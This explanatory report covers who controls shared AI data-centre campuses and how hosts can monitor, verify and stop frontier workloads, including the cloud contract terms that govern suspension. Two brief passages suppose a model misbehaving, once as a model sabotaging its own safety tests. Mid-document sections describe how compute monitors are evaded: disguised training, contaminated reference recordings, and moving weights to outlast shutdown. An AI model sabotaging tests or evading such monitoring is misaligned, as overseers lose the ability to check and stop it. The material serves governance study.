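# Who controls shared frontier compute and who can enforce safety on it

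## The layers of an AI data centre and who can own each

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. A cluster sits in a data centre, a warehouse-like building with a heavy electricity supply and a cooling plant, and several such buildings on one site make up a campus. The company that trains and holds a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is its developer. Developers rarely own all of a campus they depend on. An infrastructure fund may own the land, a joint venture the building and a leasing firm the chips, and the on-site staff may work for another company. Governments act as investors and customers, and they also license chip exports.

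Enforcing a safety rule for advanced AI requires someone to notice a violation and someone able to stop it, whether thieves get into the network, a customer puts a model to a forbidden use, or the model itself misbehaves. There is little doubt about who is responsible when one company owns the whole campus, but when six companies share it, each may have good reason to think the job belongs to another. A regulator may also find that the company with the legal duty to act has no means of doing so.

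### Up through the layers of one campus

Imagine a campus of four long halls on former farmland, where a developer trains models in some months and answers users' requests in others.

The bottom layer is the land and the power connection. A property company or a fund typically owns the land, and the local utility owns the line that feeds it. The connection can be worth more than the land. Parts of Europe have queues of seven to ten years for one, according to *Joint ventures powering the data center build-out*, a market guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, and sites with power already secured sell at a large premium. Some campuses generate their own electricity instead. The power company VoltaGrid is to own and run more than 2,300 megawatts of generators to supply the data centres of Oracle, a cloud company. Whoever runs the generators or the substation can cut power to the campus, which stops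 every job at once, harmless or not, when the batteries and backup supplies run down.

The next layer is the building, which the site owner owns along with the land. Whoever runs the building has more power over the tenant than an ordinary landlord does, because they control the cooling. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts for each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. AI racks now commonly exceed that limit and need liquid cooling. If someone shuts off the coolant, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. A landlord can also lock the doors, but cannot end one particular computing job among thousands, because owning the building doesn't give access to the software.

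The chips may belong to the developer, a leasing company, or a host, which is a company that supplies working machines to a developer under contract. A leasing company owns the hardware but usually has no staff on site. The on-site staff answer to the operator, which runs the facility day to day and may or may not own it. They can power down a single rack, pull a cable or walk out with a disk, so their background checks matter as much as encryption.

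The layer above the chips is the software that assigns machines to customers. On rented hardware, the host controls this software and can use it to block an account, withdraw a server or end a single job within seconds without interrupting other jobs. The owners of lower layers cannot act this precisely. Large developers also run their own allocation system on top of the host's. Anthropic spent years building what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which it uses to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at several cloud companies.

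The next layer is the model. The developer normally owns its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and can make the model refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. But the weights are a file, and a developer that serves many users keeps copies at several sites, so stopping one campus may reduce capacity and leave the model running elsewhere. Anyone who steals a copy can run it beyond the reach of every owner on the original campus.

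End users are the top layer and own nothing in it. They have accounts, which let them send requests and keep the outputs, and they can stop using the service. A very large user, such as an army, may also be able to negotiate terms that no private subscriber would get.

### Six ways to divide a campus

The market has a handful of standard arrangements for splitting these layers. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though contracts vary.

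| Arrangement | Building | Chips | Day-to-day running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare building lease | Landlord | Tenant, or a leasing company | Tenant |
| Colocation | Landlord, with several tenants inside | Each tenant brings its own | Each tenant runs its servers; the landlord runs power, cooling and the front gate |
| Rented machines | Host, or the host's landlord | Host, or a leasing company | Host keeps the hardware working; the customer runs the jobs |
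| Managed cloud service | Cloud company, or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company, including much of the software |
| Equity joint venture | A company that the partners own together | Often the tenant | One of the partners, or the tenant |
| State-funded facility | The state or a state fund, in whole or part | The state or the private partner | A private company |

Real campuses combine several of these, as the Stargate sites that OpenAI uses in the United States do. The boundaries between them can also be unclear. *From Cloud to Compliance*, a guide by Kurzer, Chally and colleagues at the law firm Vinson & Elkins, explains that colocation tenants share power, cooling, bandwidth and physical security but operate their servers independently. A lease can also include services, and if an outside firm manages the servers and supplies the IT staff, a tenant may own every chip in the hall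 but employ nobody there.

The same guide advises a company in the middle of the chain to match its promises to customers with "back-to-back" obligations on its own suppliers, so that it doesn't owe customers more than its suppliers owe it. This matters for safety because security rules have to be passed down the chain in the same way. If a developer insists on vetted staff and the host agrees, the rule applies to the guards and technicians only if the host's contracts with the landlord and the maintenance firm, and any contracts further down the chain, contain it too.

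In a joint venture, the size of a party's stake doesn't reliably show who runs the facility. A&O Shearman's guide describes a $7 billion venture to build data centres in Frankfurt, Paris and Northern Virginia, in which the investment firm Blackstone holds 80 per cent and the data centre company Digital Realty holds 20 per cent. Digital Realty manages development and operations for a fee. The energy industry would call Blackstone a non-operating owner, meaning a party with a share in a facility that another party runs. Meta gave up most of the economic interest in its Hyperion campus when funds managed by Blue Owl Capital joined it in a venture of about $27 billion, but Meta handles construction, manages the property and leases the finished campus back.

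A&O Shearman list the rights that a large technology company seeks as a part-owner of a data centre: governance, approval of capital spending, limits on transferring stakes, and exclusivity. They list security separately, with uptime, among the things the company wants as a tenant. This suggests that security enters these deals because the tenant asks for it. An investor who owns 80 per cent of the data centre but has no machines in it has less reason to ask for security.

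State-funded facilities are older than the AI boom. The US Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses some of the country's largest supercomputers, and a private non-profit company, UT-Battelle, manages it. Although the government has the owner's rights, UT-Battelle employs the staff, so a government official who wants a machine stopped has to contact the company.

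### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's prospectus shows how far ownership of the layers is now divided between companies. A prospectus is the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, and it must disclose what the company owes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its first version on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

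The three big cloud companies account for about 31 per cent of the total, which stood at $895.4 billion at the time of the 2 November amendment. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes their minimums from that amendment: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, or $276.2 billion together. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the machines. It can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it may also drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. So if Anthropic lost confidence in a host's security and could not prove a breach, it could move its models out but would still owe the minimums.

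Its other suppliers include the chip company Broadcom, which leases it equipment; smaller hosts such as Lambda and Nscale; and SpaceX, which rents it data centre capacity. Some of what they have promised may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier's finding finance, a facility or regulatory approval (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Lambda, for example, has yet to secure the lease on its facility, and about $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends if it fails to do so. Any security rules for the building have to wait until Lambda and the landlord agree on the lease.

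Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to depend less on the cloud companies, though it involves little ownership. Forlini explains that partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres on a continuing basis, while Anthropic leases the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Accelerators are the AI chips, which Anthropic chooses after committing to the building. The first such facility opened in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack, a cloud company, as a provider of development and operations services.

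The spending figures fit this description. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure as a running expense. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Under a deal from August, the Australian financial group Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC own and fund new data centres in the United States, and Anthropic pays rent, as Dina reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026). GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, according to Macquarie, so a foreign state's savings now help fund data centres that an American AI developer rents.

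Leasing chips directly should give Anthropic more say over the software that allocates them, and a property fund, as landlord, does not offer a competing chatbot. Anthropic still relies on others for the building, cooling and staff. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of twenty. A power supplier could therefore serve several generations of chips, and conceivably more than one tenant.

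### Four questions, and what counts as an answer

For any shared site, however its owners have divided it, four questions bring out who is responsible for safety.

1. Who sets the security rules, for the people and doors as well as for the network?
2. Who decides which workloads may run? A workload is a computing job, such as training a model or answering users' requests.
3. Who can order a shutdown, whether of one job, one customer or the whole site?
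4. Who must hear about an incident, from whom, and how soon?

A legal right to act, a physical ability to act and an incentive to act can belong to three different parties, so the question of control has to be asked separately for each. Cruzes draws part of this distinction by separating "legal sovereignty", which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from "operational sovereignty", the capacity to observe a system, decide and act on it. A landlord whose lease forbids unlawful use has a legal right but cannot tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one. The engineer at the on-site gas plant could stop the run immediately but has no authority to do so. Shutdown authority, meaning a recognised right to order a stop, is a legal power, and it is worth little unless somebody has the physical ability to carry out the order.

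Lenders and power suppliers often ask for step-in rights, which let them take over a contract or a facility if the original party defaults. A bank that had no role in running the data centre could then choose its operator.

Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, because it needs thousands of chips working in sync and few sites can house them. If a host cuts off a developer partway through a training run, the developer cannot easily continue it elsewhere, even if its orchestration software is good at rerouting users' requests. This gives the host a good deal of leverage, at least in theory.

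Whether a host would suspend a customer depends on its incentives, and Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offers up to $20 billion more in financing. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion and offers up to $15 billion more, in steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on under their commercial agreements. These shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main holders of its non-voting common stock as "strategic business partners". The stakes give the suppliers little formal say over how Anthropic behaves but a strong interest in its continued growth. Amazon's $110.0 billion contract with Anthropic alone equals about 19 per cent of the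 order backlog at Amazon's cloud business, by Sean's calculation. A host in that position would lose heavily by suspending its customer, even if the contract plainly allowed it.

However, a host that wants its machines back has a motive to interpret the rules strictly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Whether this motive outweighs a host's interest in keeping the customer probably depends on the market for chips. A host can put a suspended customer's machines to other use the same week when compute is scarce, but it needs the customer when there is a glut.

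## What the company running the machines can see and stop

A host can enforce a safety rule only if it can tell when a customer is breaking it. Hosts do not normally look at a customer's code or data unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or the cluster needs repair, and few developers would trust their model weights to a host that did. So a host has to judge a job by how many chips it uses, for how long, and how those chips behave.

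*Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) is the main source of the idea that this outside view could serve AI safety. It proposed four roles for hosts. As securers, hosts protect the buildings, hardware and networks. As record keepers, they store data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the work matches what the customers declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. The paper based these roles on those of banks, which must watch for money laundering, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

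Hosts were readier for some of these roles than for others. They already kept the records. Their security could stop opportunistic thieves but was "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. They could easily cut off an account but not a particular model, because they could not see which model a customer was running. Heim and colleagues also warned that a host with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI or Amazon with Anthropic, has a strong incentive to collude with it on false reports. They wanted extra outside scrutiny in those cases.

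### What a host sees without reading anything

A host's most reliable information about a customer comes from billing. The host knows which chips the customer has, how many, and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly falsify this because the host allocates the machines itself. The host also knows the network layout, and so which machines could be working together on one job. Hosts monitor power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the cluster running properly, and some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues pieced this together from privacy policies and interviews with six commercial hosts in the winter of 2023–24. They thought a customer could distort the traffic and the chip readings, but that doing so would probably slow down its work.

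The size of an order can help the company running the machines infer what a customer plans to do. In 2024, a customer that asked for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably meant to train a large model. That inference is weaker now because developers also need enormous clusters to answer users' requests.

Companies lower in the computing stack see less. A colocation landlord may see little more than the electricity meter and the data cables leaving the hall.

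### Training or serving?

Training and serving leave different physical traces. In training, the chips run the model on a batch of data, work out how each weight should change, exchange the results, update the model, and repeat. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. On a large cluster, power use also rises while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power use in serving depends on when users send requests, so it has no such regular cycle.

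The best evidence in 2024 came from classifiers that had identified AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that they would be as accurate in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a host would meet, and customers might disguise their work. Even an error rate of 5 per cent could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

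In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect disguised training. They made 1,404 runs of training, serving and unrelated work on nine models of NVIDIA chip, and once a second recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Then, in five rounds, they devised ways to hide training and retrained the classifier to catch them. When they spread disguised training over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it, even when it had not been retrained on that disguise. It did worst against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked, catching between 43 and 87 per cent of those it had not been retrained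 on.

These results are most useful to a host watching a tenant who controls only the software inside a rented machine. They help less if the tenant can also falsify the readings, as a developer that runs its own servers might. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to the power cable of one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, serving and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Their hardest case was a customer who retrains only a small part of a model, in short bursts between stretches of ordinary serving. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of this retraining when the disguise was not in its training data, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to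 detect the brief dip in power when the weights change. Detecting such small retraining jobs is less useful for finding a frontier training run than for finding someone who is stripping the safeguards from a finished model.

A probe can also check a customer's declaration without any examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200 and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared serving, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. However, the method is vulnerable to contaminated reference recordings. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold, the alarm missed every trace of one kind of hidden training, and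 its behaviour on honest work showed no sign of the fault.

Putting probes on every chip would be a large undertaking at a site with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a single meter on the whole building's power supply instead. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time, provided that it took at least two readings a second. An operator could disguise a run by varying the amount of work in each cycle, but in small training experiments this needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model, and a full day of metering still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. If the method works on a real campus, even a landlord or a power company could tell whether a large training run was under way. However, batteries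 big enough to smooth out the site's demand would defeat the method, and nobody has yet tried it on a real facility.

The other experiments were also small, with at most eight chips working together. They classified workloads as either training or serving, but the industry increasingly mixes the two. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers, which looks like serving, and then learns from the graded results. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among the kinds of ordinary training.

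### Counting the operations

A host can also estimate how much computation a customer has used. The formula is simple:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster of 220,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed. It would pass 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a since-rescinded US executive order, in about 13 days.

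The host knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, but the 40 per cent is an assumption. At 100 per cent, which no real training run achieves, the total would be 5.7 × 10²⁶, so the host can be confident that the customer did no more than that. It knows much less about the minimum, since the chips may have stood idle. Modest changes in the inputs also change the result a good deal. Heim and colleagues suggest that 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34 per cent of peak, but if each chip's peak is 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is nearer 1.6 × 10²⁶.

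The host also has to assume a peak speed, which depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA's older A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. A host that assumed 16 bits when the customer used 8 would undercount the operations by half. Developers train large models at 8 bits, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the host cannot safely assume 16 bits.

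The example also assumes that all 220,000 chips worked on one job for the whole month. They could instead have trained ten smaller models, or spent half their time serving users. To divide the total between jobs, the host must use the classifiers described above or rely on what the customer reports. A customer could also split one training run between several hosts, and each host would see only its own part. Heim and colleagues therefore advise hosts to watch the rate of computation as well as the total.

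Electricity use is a poor check on how much computing a machine is doing, though it is much better at showing what kind. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on A100s. It calculated that, in the worst case, even a perfect power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's whole capacity in the declared number format. The figure falls to 5.9 per cent if the inspector can rerun the declared work under known settings and the operator accepts the strictest limits the paper considered.

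None of these methods can show what a model is for, what data it was trained on, or whether the developer ran a safety test. A test of whether a model will help design a weapon consists of questions and answers, so from outside it looks like any other use of the model. To confirm that the test was run, a host would need to see the code and data or receive some proof about them.

### Encryption that shuts the host out

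Developers have good reason to limit what their hosts can see. Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage and on the network, but the chips have to process them in readable form, and a host's administrator could copy them then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the weights in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the host's own software cannot read. This protection now covers the processor, the AI chips and the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a full rack of 72 chips, and a version for frontier developers that use other companies' infrastructure.

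Confidential computing slows serving only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight B200 chips. Well-configured serving slowed by 1 to 3 per cent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because chips exchange more data in training and have to encrypt it. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably hopes for low figures. They did not measure traffic between machines, which a frontier training run depends on, and they expect it to be harder to protect without a large slowdown.

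Confidential computing hides some of the information that Heim and colleagues expected the host to have. NVIDIA's profiling tool can normally trace a chip's calculations in detail, but this tracing is turned off in protected mode to prevent leaks. The host still has its billing records and power meters. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use under confidential computing, so tests based on electricity use should still work, though none of these experiments combined such tests with confidential computing.

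The same hardware can restore some of the lost information through attestation, a signed report of what is running. To request a report, the recipient sends the chip a random number. The chip includes that number in a report on its own identity and state and signs it with a private key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for NVIDIA's chips. The number shows that nobody has replayed an old report. The main processor signs a similar report with a fingerprint of the software it loaded at startup. The recipient checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprint matches the expected program.

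Customers now usually request these reports to check up on the host. A host or a regulator could request them too, if the developer agreed in advance on which programs to approve. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that does this for safety tests. The developer and an auditor load the model, the test questions and the test program into protected hardware, run the test there and publish the signed result. The prototype worked with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A host that received such a result would know that a particular model had taken a particular test, without seeing the weights or the questions. It could not have learned this from power or billing data.

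How much an attestation reveals depends on the program it identifies. If the approved program is a general training tool, the attestation shows that the tool started but not what the developer fed into it. Signing the result of a weak safety test also doesn't make the test any better.

Attestation also makes everyone at a shared site depend on the chip makers' keys and designs. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports an attack that defeats the protections of all three leading chip makers, given physical access to the machine. The operator's technicians have that access every day, so even a developer that encrypts everything has to care which company operates the machines.

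### Ways to stop a job

Confidential computing hides a job from the host, but the host can still switch the job off. The main ways of doing this differ in speed and in how much other work they interrupt. The speeds here are rough and don't include the time taken to decide to act.

| Action | Speed | What stops | What else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the account | Seconds to minutes | Logins and new jobs; machines already running may need a separate command | All of that customer's work, harmless or not |
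| End a job or withdraw its machines | Seconds | That job | Work since the last saved copy |
| Cut the outside network | Seconds to minutes | Users' access and transfers of data | Other tenants on the same connection |
| Cut the links between machines | Seconds | Training, since the chips can no longer exchange results | Other jobs on the same switches |
| Cut power to a rack | Seconds | Everything in the rack | Any other customer in it, and evidence held in memory |
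| Cut power to the site | Minutes or longer, because of batteries and generators | Everything | Every tenant, and possibly the equipment |

The right response depends on the danger. If thieves are copying weights out of the building, cutting the outside network connection stops them and preserves the evidence. It does little about a forbidden training run, which needs almost no outside contact and could continue without the connection. The host can also slow a customer down by taking away some of the customer's machines while it asks questions.

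A host has more trouble complying when the order concerns one model. Suppose a regulator tells it to stop a dangerous model that belongs to a developer using 100,000 of the host's chips. The host cannot tell which chips are running that model, so it has to ask the developer or shut down all 100,000. If the developer is slow or unwilling to answer, the host must either do nothing or cut off a service that may have millions of users.

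Even shutting down the whole site may not stop a model whose weights are also stored elsewhere. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk and can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 80 seconds. The developer can also resume an interrupted training run from its last saved copy on another large enough cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one host can spread its work over several others, or over several countries. Stopping the model everywhere would require a list of the places that hold its weights, and normally only the developer has that list.

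## What cloud contracts say about security, permitted use and suspension

A host that can find and stop a dangerous job still needs the right to do so, or its customer may sue. That right normally comes from the contract. Small customers accept a cloud company's published terms, while a developer that spends billions negotiates its own.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, posts its standard Customer Agreement online (AWS, 2026). CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, also posts its *Terms of Service* (2022) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021). Negotiated contracts usually stay private, but CoreWeave has filed some of its largest with the US securities regulator, the SEC. These include its *Master Services Agreements* with Meta, signed in December 2023, and OpenAI, signed in May 2025, which show what big customers ask for.

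### Who secures what

Cloud companies call their division of security work "shared responsibility". The host secures the building, the hardware and the underlying systems, and the customer secures whatever it runs on them. The customer's share is largest on bare metal, meaning whole machines without the host's usual layer of software. OpenAI rents bare metal from CoreWeave.

AWS promises only "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their content. Customers must configure the services properly, back up their data and encrypt it where necessary. They are also responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including unauthorised activity such as a thief logging in with a stolen password, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

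CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI divides responsibility for security more carefully. Each company leads the investigation of incidents on its own side, and if both are at fault, they share liability for outsiders' claims in proportion to their fault. The contract treats model weights as "Processed Customer Data", like every other file OpenAI stores with CoreWeave. Liability wouldn't undo a theft of the weights, but it would fall on CoreWeave if a technician copied them because CoreWeave had neglected the agreed standards, and on OpenAI if an intruder used a poorly protected OpenAI login.

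The agreed security standards are mostly standard for the cloud industry. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and keep up with recognised schemes such as SOC 2, a common audit of service companies. OpenAI can ask for stronger security, but the contract treats this as a request for a new feature, so CoreWeave charges its costs plus a margin and may refuse if the request is technologically or commercially impracticable.

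This could be awkward for a developer that has publicly promised a certain level of security. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 called for regular outside audits of its security controls. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* linked the recommended level of protection to how dangerous a model's abilities were. None of these documents binds a host, so the developer has to write its requirements into the hosting contract and pay for them. Google has had less need to do this because it owns many of its data centres, but in June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

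OpenAI's contract lets it test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, provided it gives CoreWeave the results. OpenAI also approves the subcontractors for core services, and CoreWeave is responsible for their mistakes. Neither filed contract's main text gives a regulator or an independent auditor a right to inspect, though the separate security standards may.

### Who hears about an incident

OpenAI must tell CoreWeave about a security incident within 72 hours of learning about it. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI about one "without undue delay" and within a time limit omitted from the public version of the contract. The contract defines an incident as the loss or exposure of confidential information, or unauthorised access to certain subcontractors' facilities. A model sabotaging its own safety tests would not count unless it also exposed confidential information.

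These clauses don't require either company to tell the public or a regulator about an incident. The Meta contract also bars CoreWeave from telling third parties, expressly including regulators, without Meta's written approval, unless data protection rules require a report. If another law compels CoreWeave to disclose an incident, it must give Meta a copy. Smaller customers have no such protection, and CoreWeave's public use policy allows it to tell the police, regulators or "other appropriate third parties" about any activity it reasonably suspects is illegal.

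### One ransomware request, two policies

Use policies stack. The host's policy binds the developer, and the developer's policy binds its own customers, who may have customers of their own.

Suppose a small software company builds a coding assistant on an OpenAI model running at CoreWeave, and a user asks it for ransomware. OpenAI's usage policies forbid malicious hacking, so OpenAI can make the model refuse, ban the user or cut off the software company. Anthropic has similar powers over its customers, and its terms for schools let it end access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse.

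The same request also breaks the host's rules. CoreWeave's public policy bans malware and makes the customer responsible for violations by its end users. AWS goes further and treats a customer as having done whatever it permits or helps others to do. It also requires a customer that learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that user immediately. Google Cloud's October 2025 policy bars customers from allowing "third parties or Your End Users" to misuse its services, whereas the July 2025 version mentioned only third parties.

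OpenAI negotiated a softer duty in its contract with CoreWeave, which requires it to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to suspend an offending user within a commercially reasonable time. The contract defines a user as anyone who accesses OpenAI's environment on the rented machines, and it isn't obvious that this covers someone using a coding assistant two companies away.

In practice, CoreWeave would probably never learn of the request, because hosts do not normally read their customers' data and confidential computing can prevent them from doing so. The OpenAI contract also restricts the statistics CoreWeave may collect to those about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, and they must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. A host that analysed power readings to work out what OpenAI was training might well breach this clause.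 The Meta contract is looser and allows CoreWeave to monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics from it, as long as they don't identify Meta or include its data.

The host therefore relies mainly on the developer to enforce the host's policy, which works well enough when the two companies' policies agree. If the host's policy is stricter, the host may act against the developer for something the developer allows. If it suspends the developer's whole account, customers who obeyed both policies also lose service. If the developer's policy is stricter, the host does not enforce the extra rules, so a user whom the developer bans can rent machines from the same host and run an open model there.

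A strict host policy can get in the way of safety testing. One standard safety test checks whether a model can break into computers, and it may involve writing malware. CoreWeave's public policy bans "any security or malware research on or using CoreWeave Services" without its written consent. A small developer that followed the policy literally would need permission to run such a test. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated a right to carry out security testing that covers malware research on CoreWeave's systems.

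### When the host may cut a customer off

AWS may suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services "or any third party", could harm its systems or other customers, could expose anyone to liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer that materially breaches the agreement, doesn't pay its bills or becomes insolvent. The rule on material breach was still in the version dated 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The customer remains liable for charges during the suspension.

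The other large cloud companies had similar powers in their 2025 standard terms. Google could suspend a customer that failed to correct a policy violation within 24 hours of being asked, and could act immediately to protect its infrastructure. Microsoft agreed to suspend service only as far as reasonably necessary, and normally after notice. Oracle could suspend service for illegal use, a policy violation or a significant threat to its services. Cloud companies sometimes use these powers against important customers, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

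The negotiated contracts are narrower, and OpenAI's is much the narrowest.

| Ground for action | AWS, standard | CoreWeave, standard | CoreWeave–Meta, 2023 | CoreWeave–OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the use policy | Suspension if the breach is material | Suspension or termination at CoreWeave's discretion | A breach of contract; termination if it is material and Meta doesn't fix it | Neither; OpenAI covers outsiders' claims |
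| Security threat | Suspension, including for threats to third parties | Suspension under the use policy | Suspension for threats to CoreWeave's or its suppliers' systems | No separate ground; OpenAI can request suspension |
| Unpaid fees | Suspension | Suspension | Suspension | Suspension if the fees are undisputed, after notice |
| No stated reason | Termination on 30 days' notice | No clause found | No clause found | No clause in the published text |
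| Governing law | Washington State, for at least some customers | New York | New York | New York |

Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave may limit or suspend the service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect the security of its systems, or in response to a government demand. Ending the contract takes longer because Meta first gets time to fix a breach. If Meta doesn't fix it, Meta owes the fees for the rest of the term, less whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the machines reserved for Meta.

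Under the OpenAI contract, by contrast, CoreWeave may not suspend service "at any time for any reason" except those listed. It may suspend service if OpenAI asks it to or has not paid its fees. The other permitted reasons are a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension; a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave; an outage that both companies have agreed to; and force majeure, meaning an unforeseeable event outside CoreWeave's control. Even then, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order if OpenAI wishes, and use its best efforts to restore service. OpenAI generally pays nothing while its machines are off, so CoreWeave loses revenue during a suspension.

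CoreWeave has no right to terminate the contract over a breach of the use policy, or even over illegal use. Its one remedy is indemnity, which means that OpenAI covers CoreWeave's costs only if a third party makes a claim against CoreWeave. Other serious breaches, such as persistently poor security, could still end the contract after a period to fix them. Even after termination, CoreWeave must normally keep serving OpenAI for a transition period.

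The contract requires OpenAI to follow the use policy, but the next sentence omits that policy from the list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach. The omission was almost certainly deliberate. The limit on CoreWeave's remedies should hold even if the use policy contains the usual termination clause. The policy is an exhibit, and exhibits outrank the main text if the two conflict, but the limit applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary".

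### Parler v. Amazon

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a host may cut off a large customer over what that customer's users do. The best-known case concerned Parler, a social network hosted on AWS and popular with supporters of Donald Trump.

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account late the next day. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it thought encouraged violence, and had concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such material. Parler went offline and sued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, that AWS had conspired with Twitter, a Parler competitor and AWS customer, and that AWS had unlawfully interfered with its business. It asked the federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore the service during the case.

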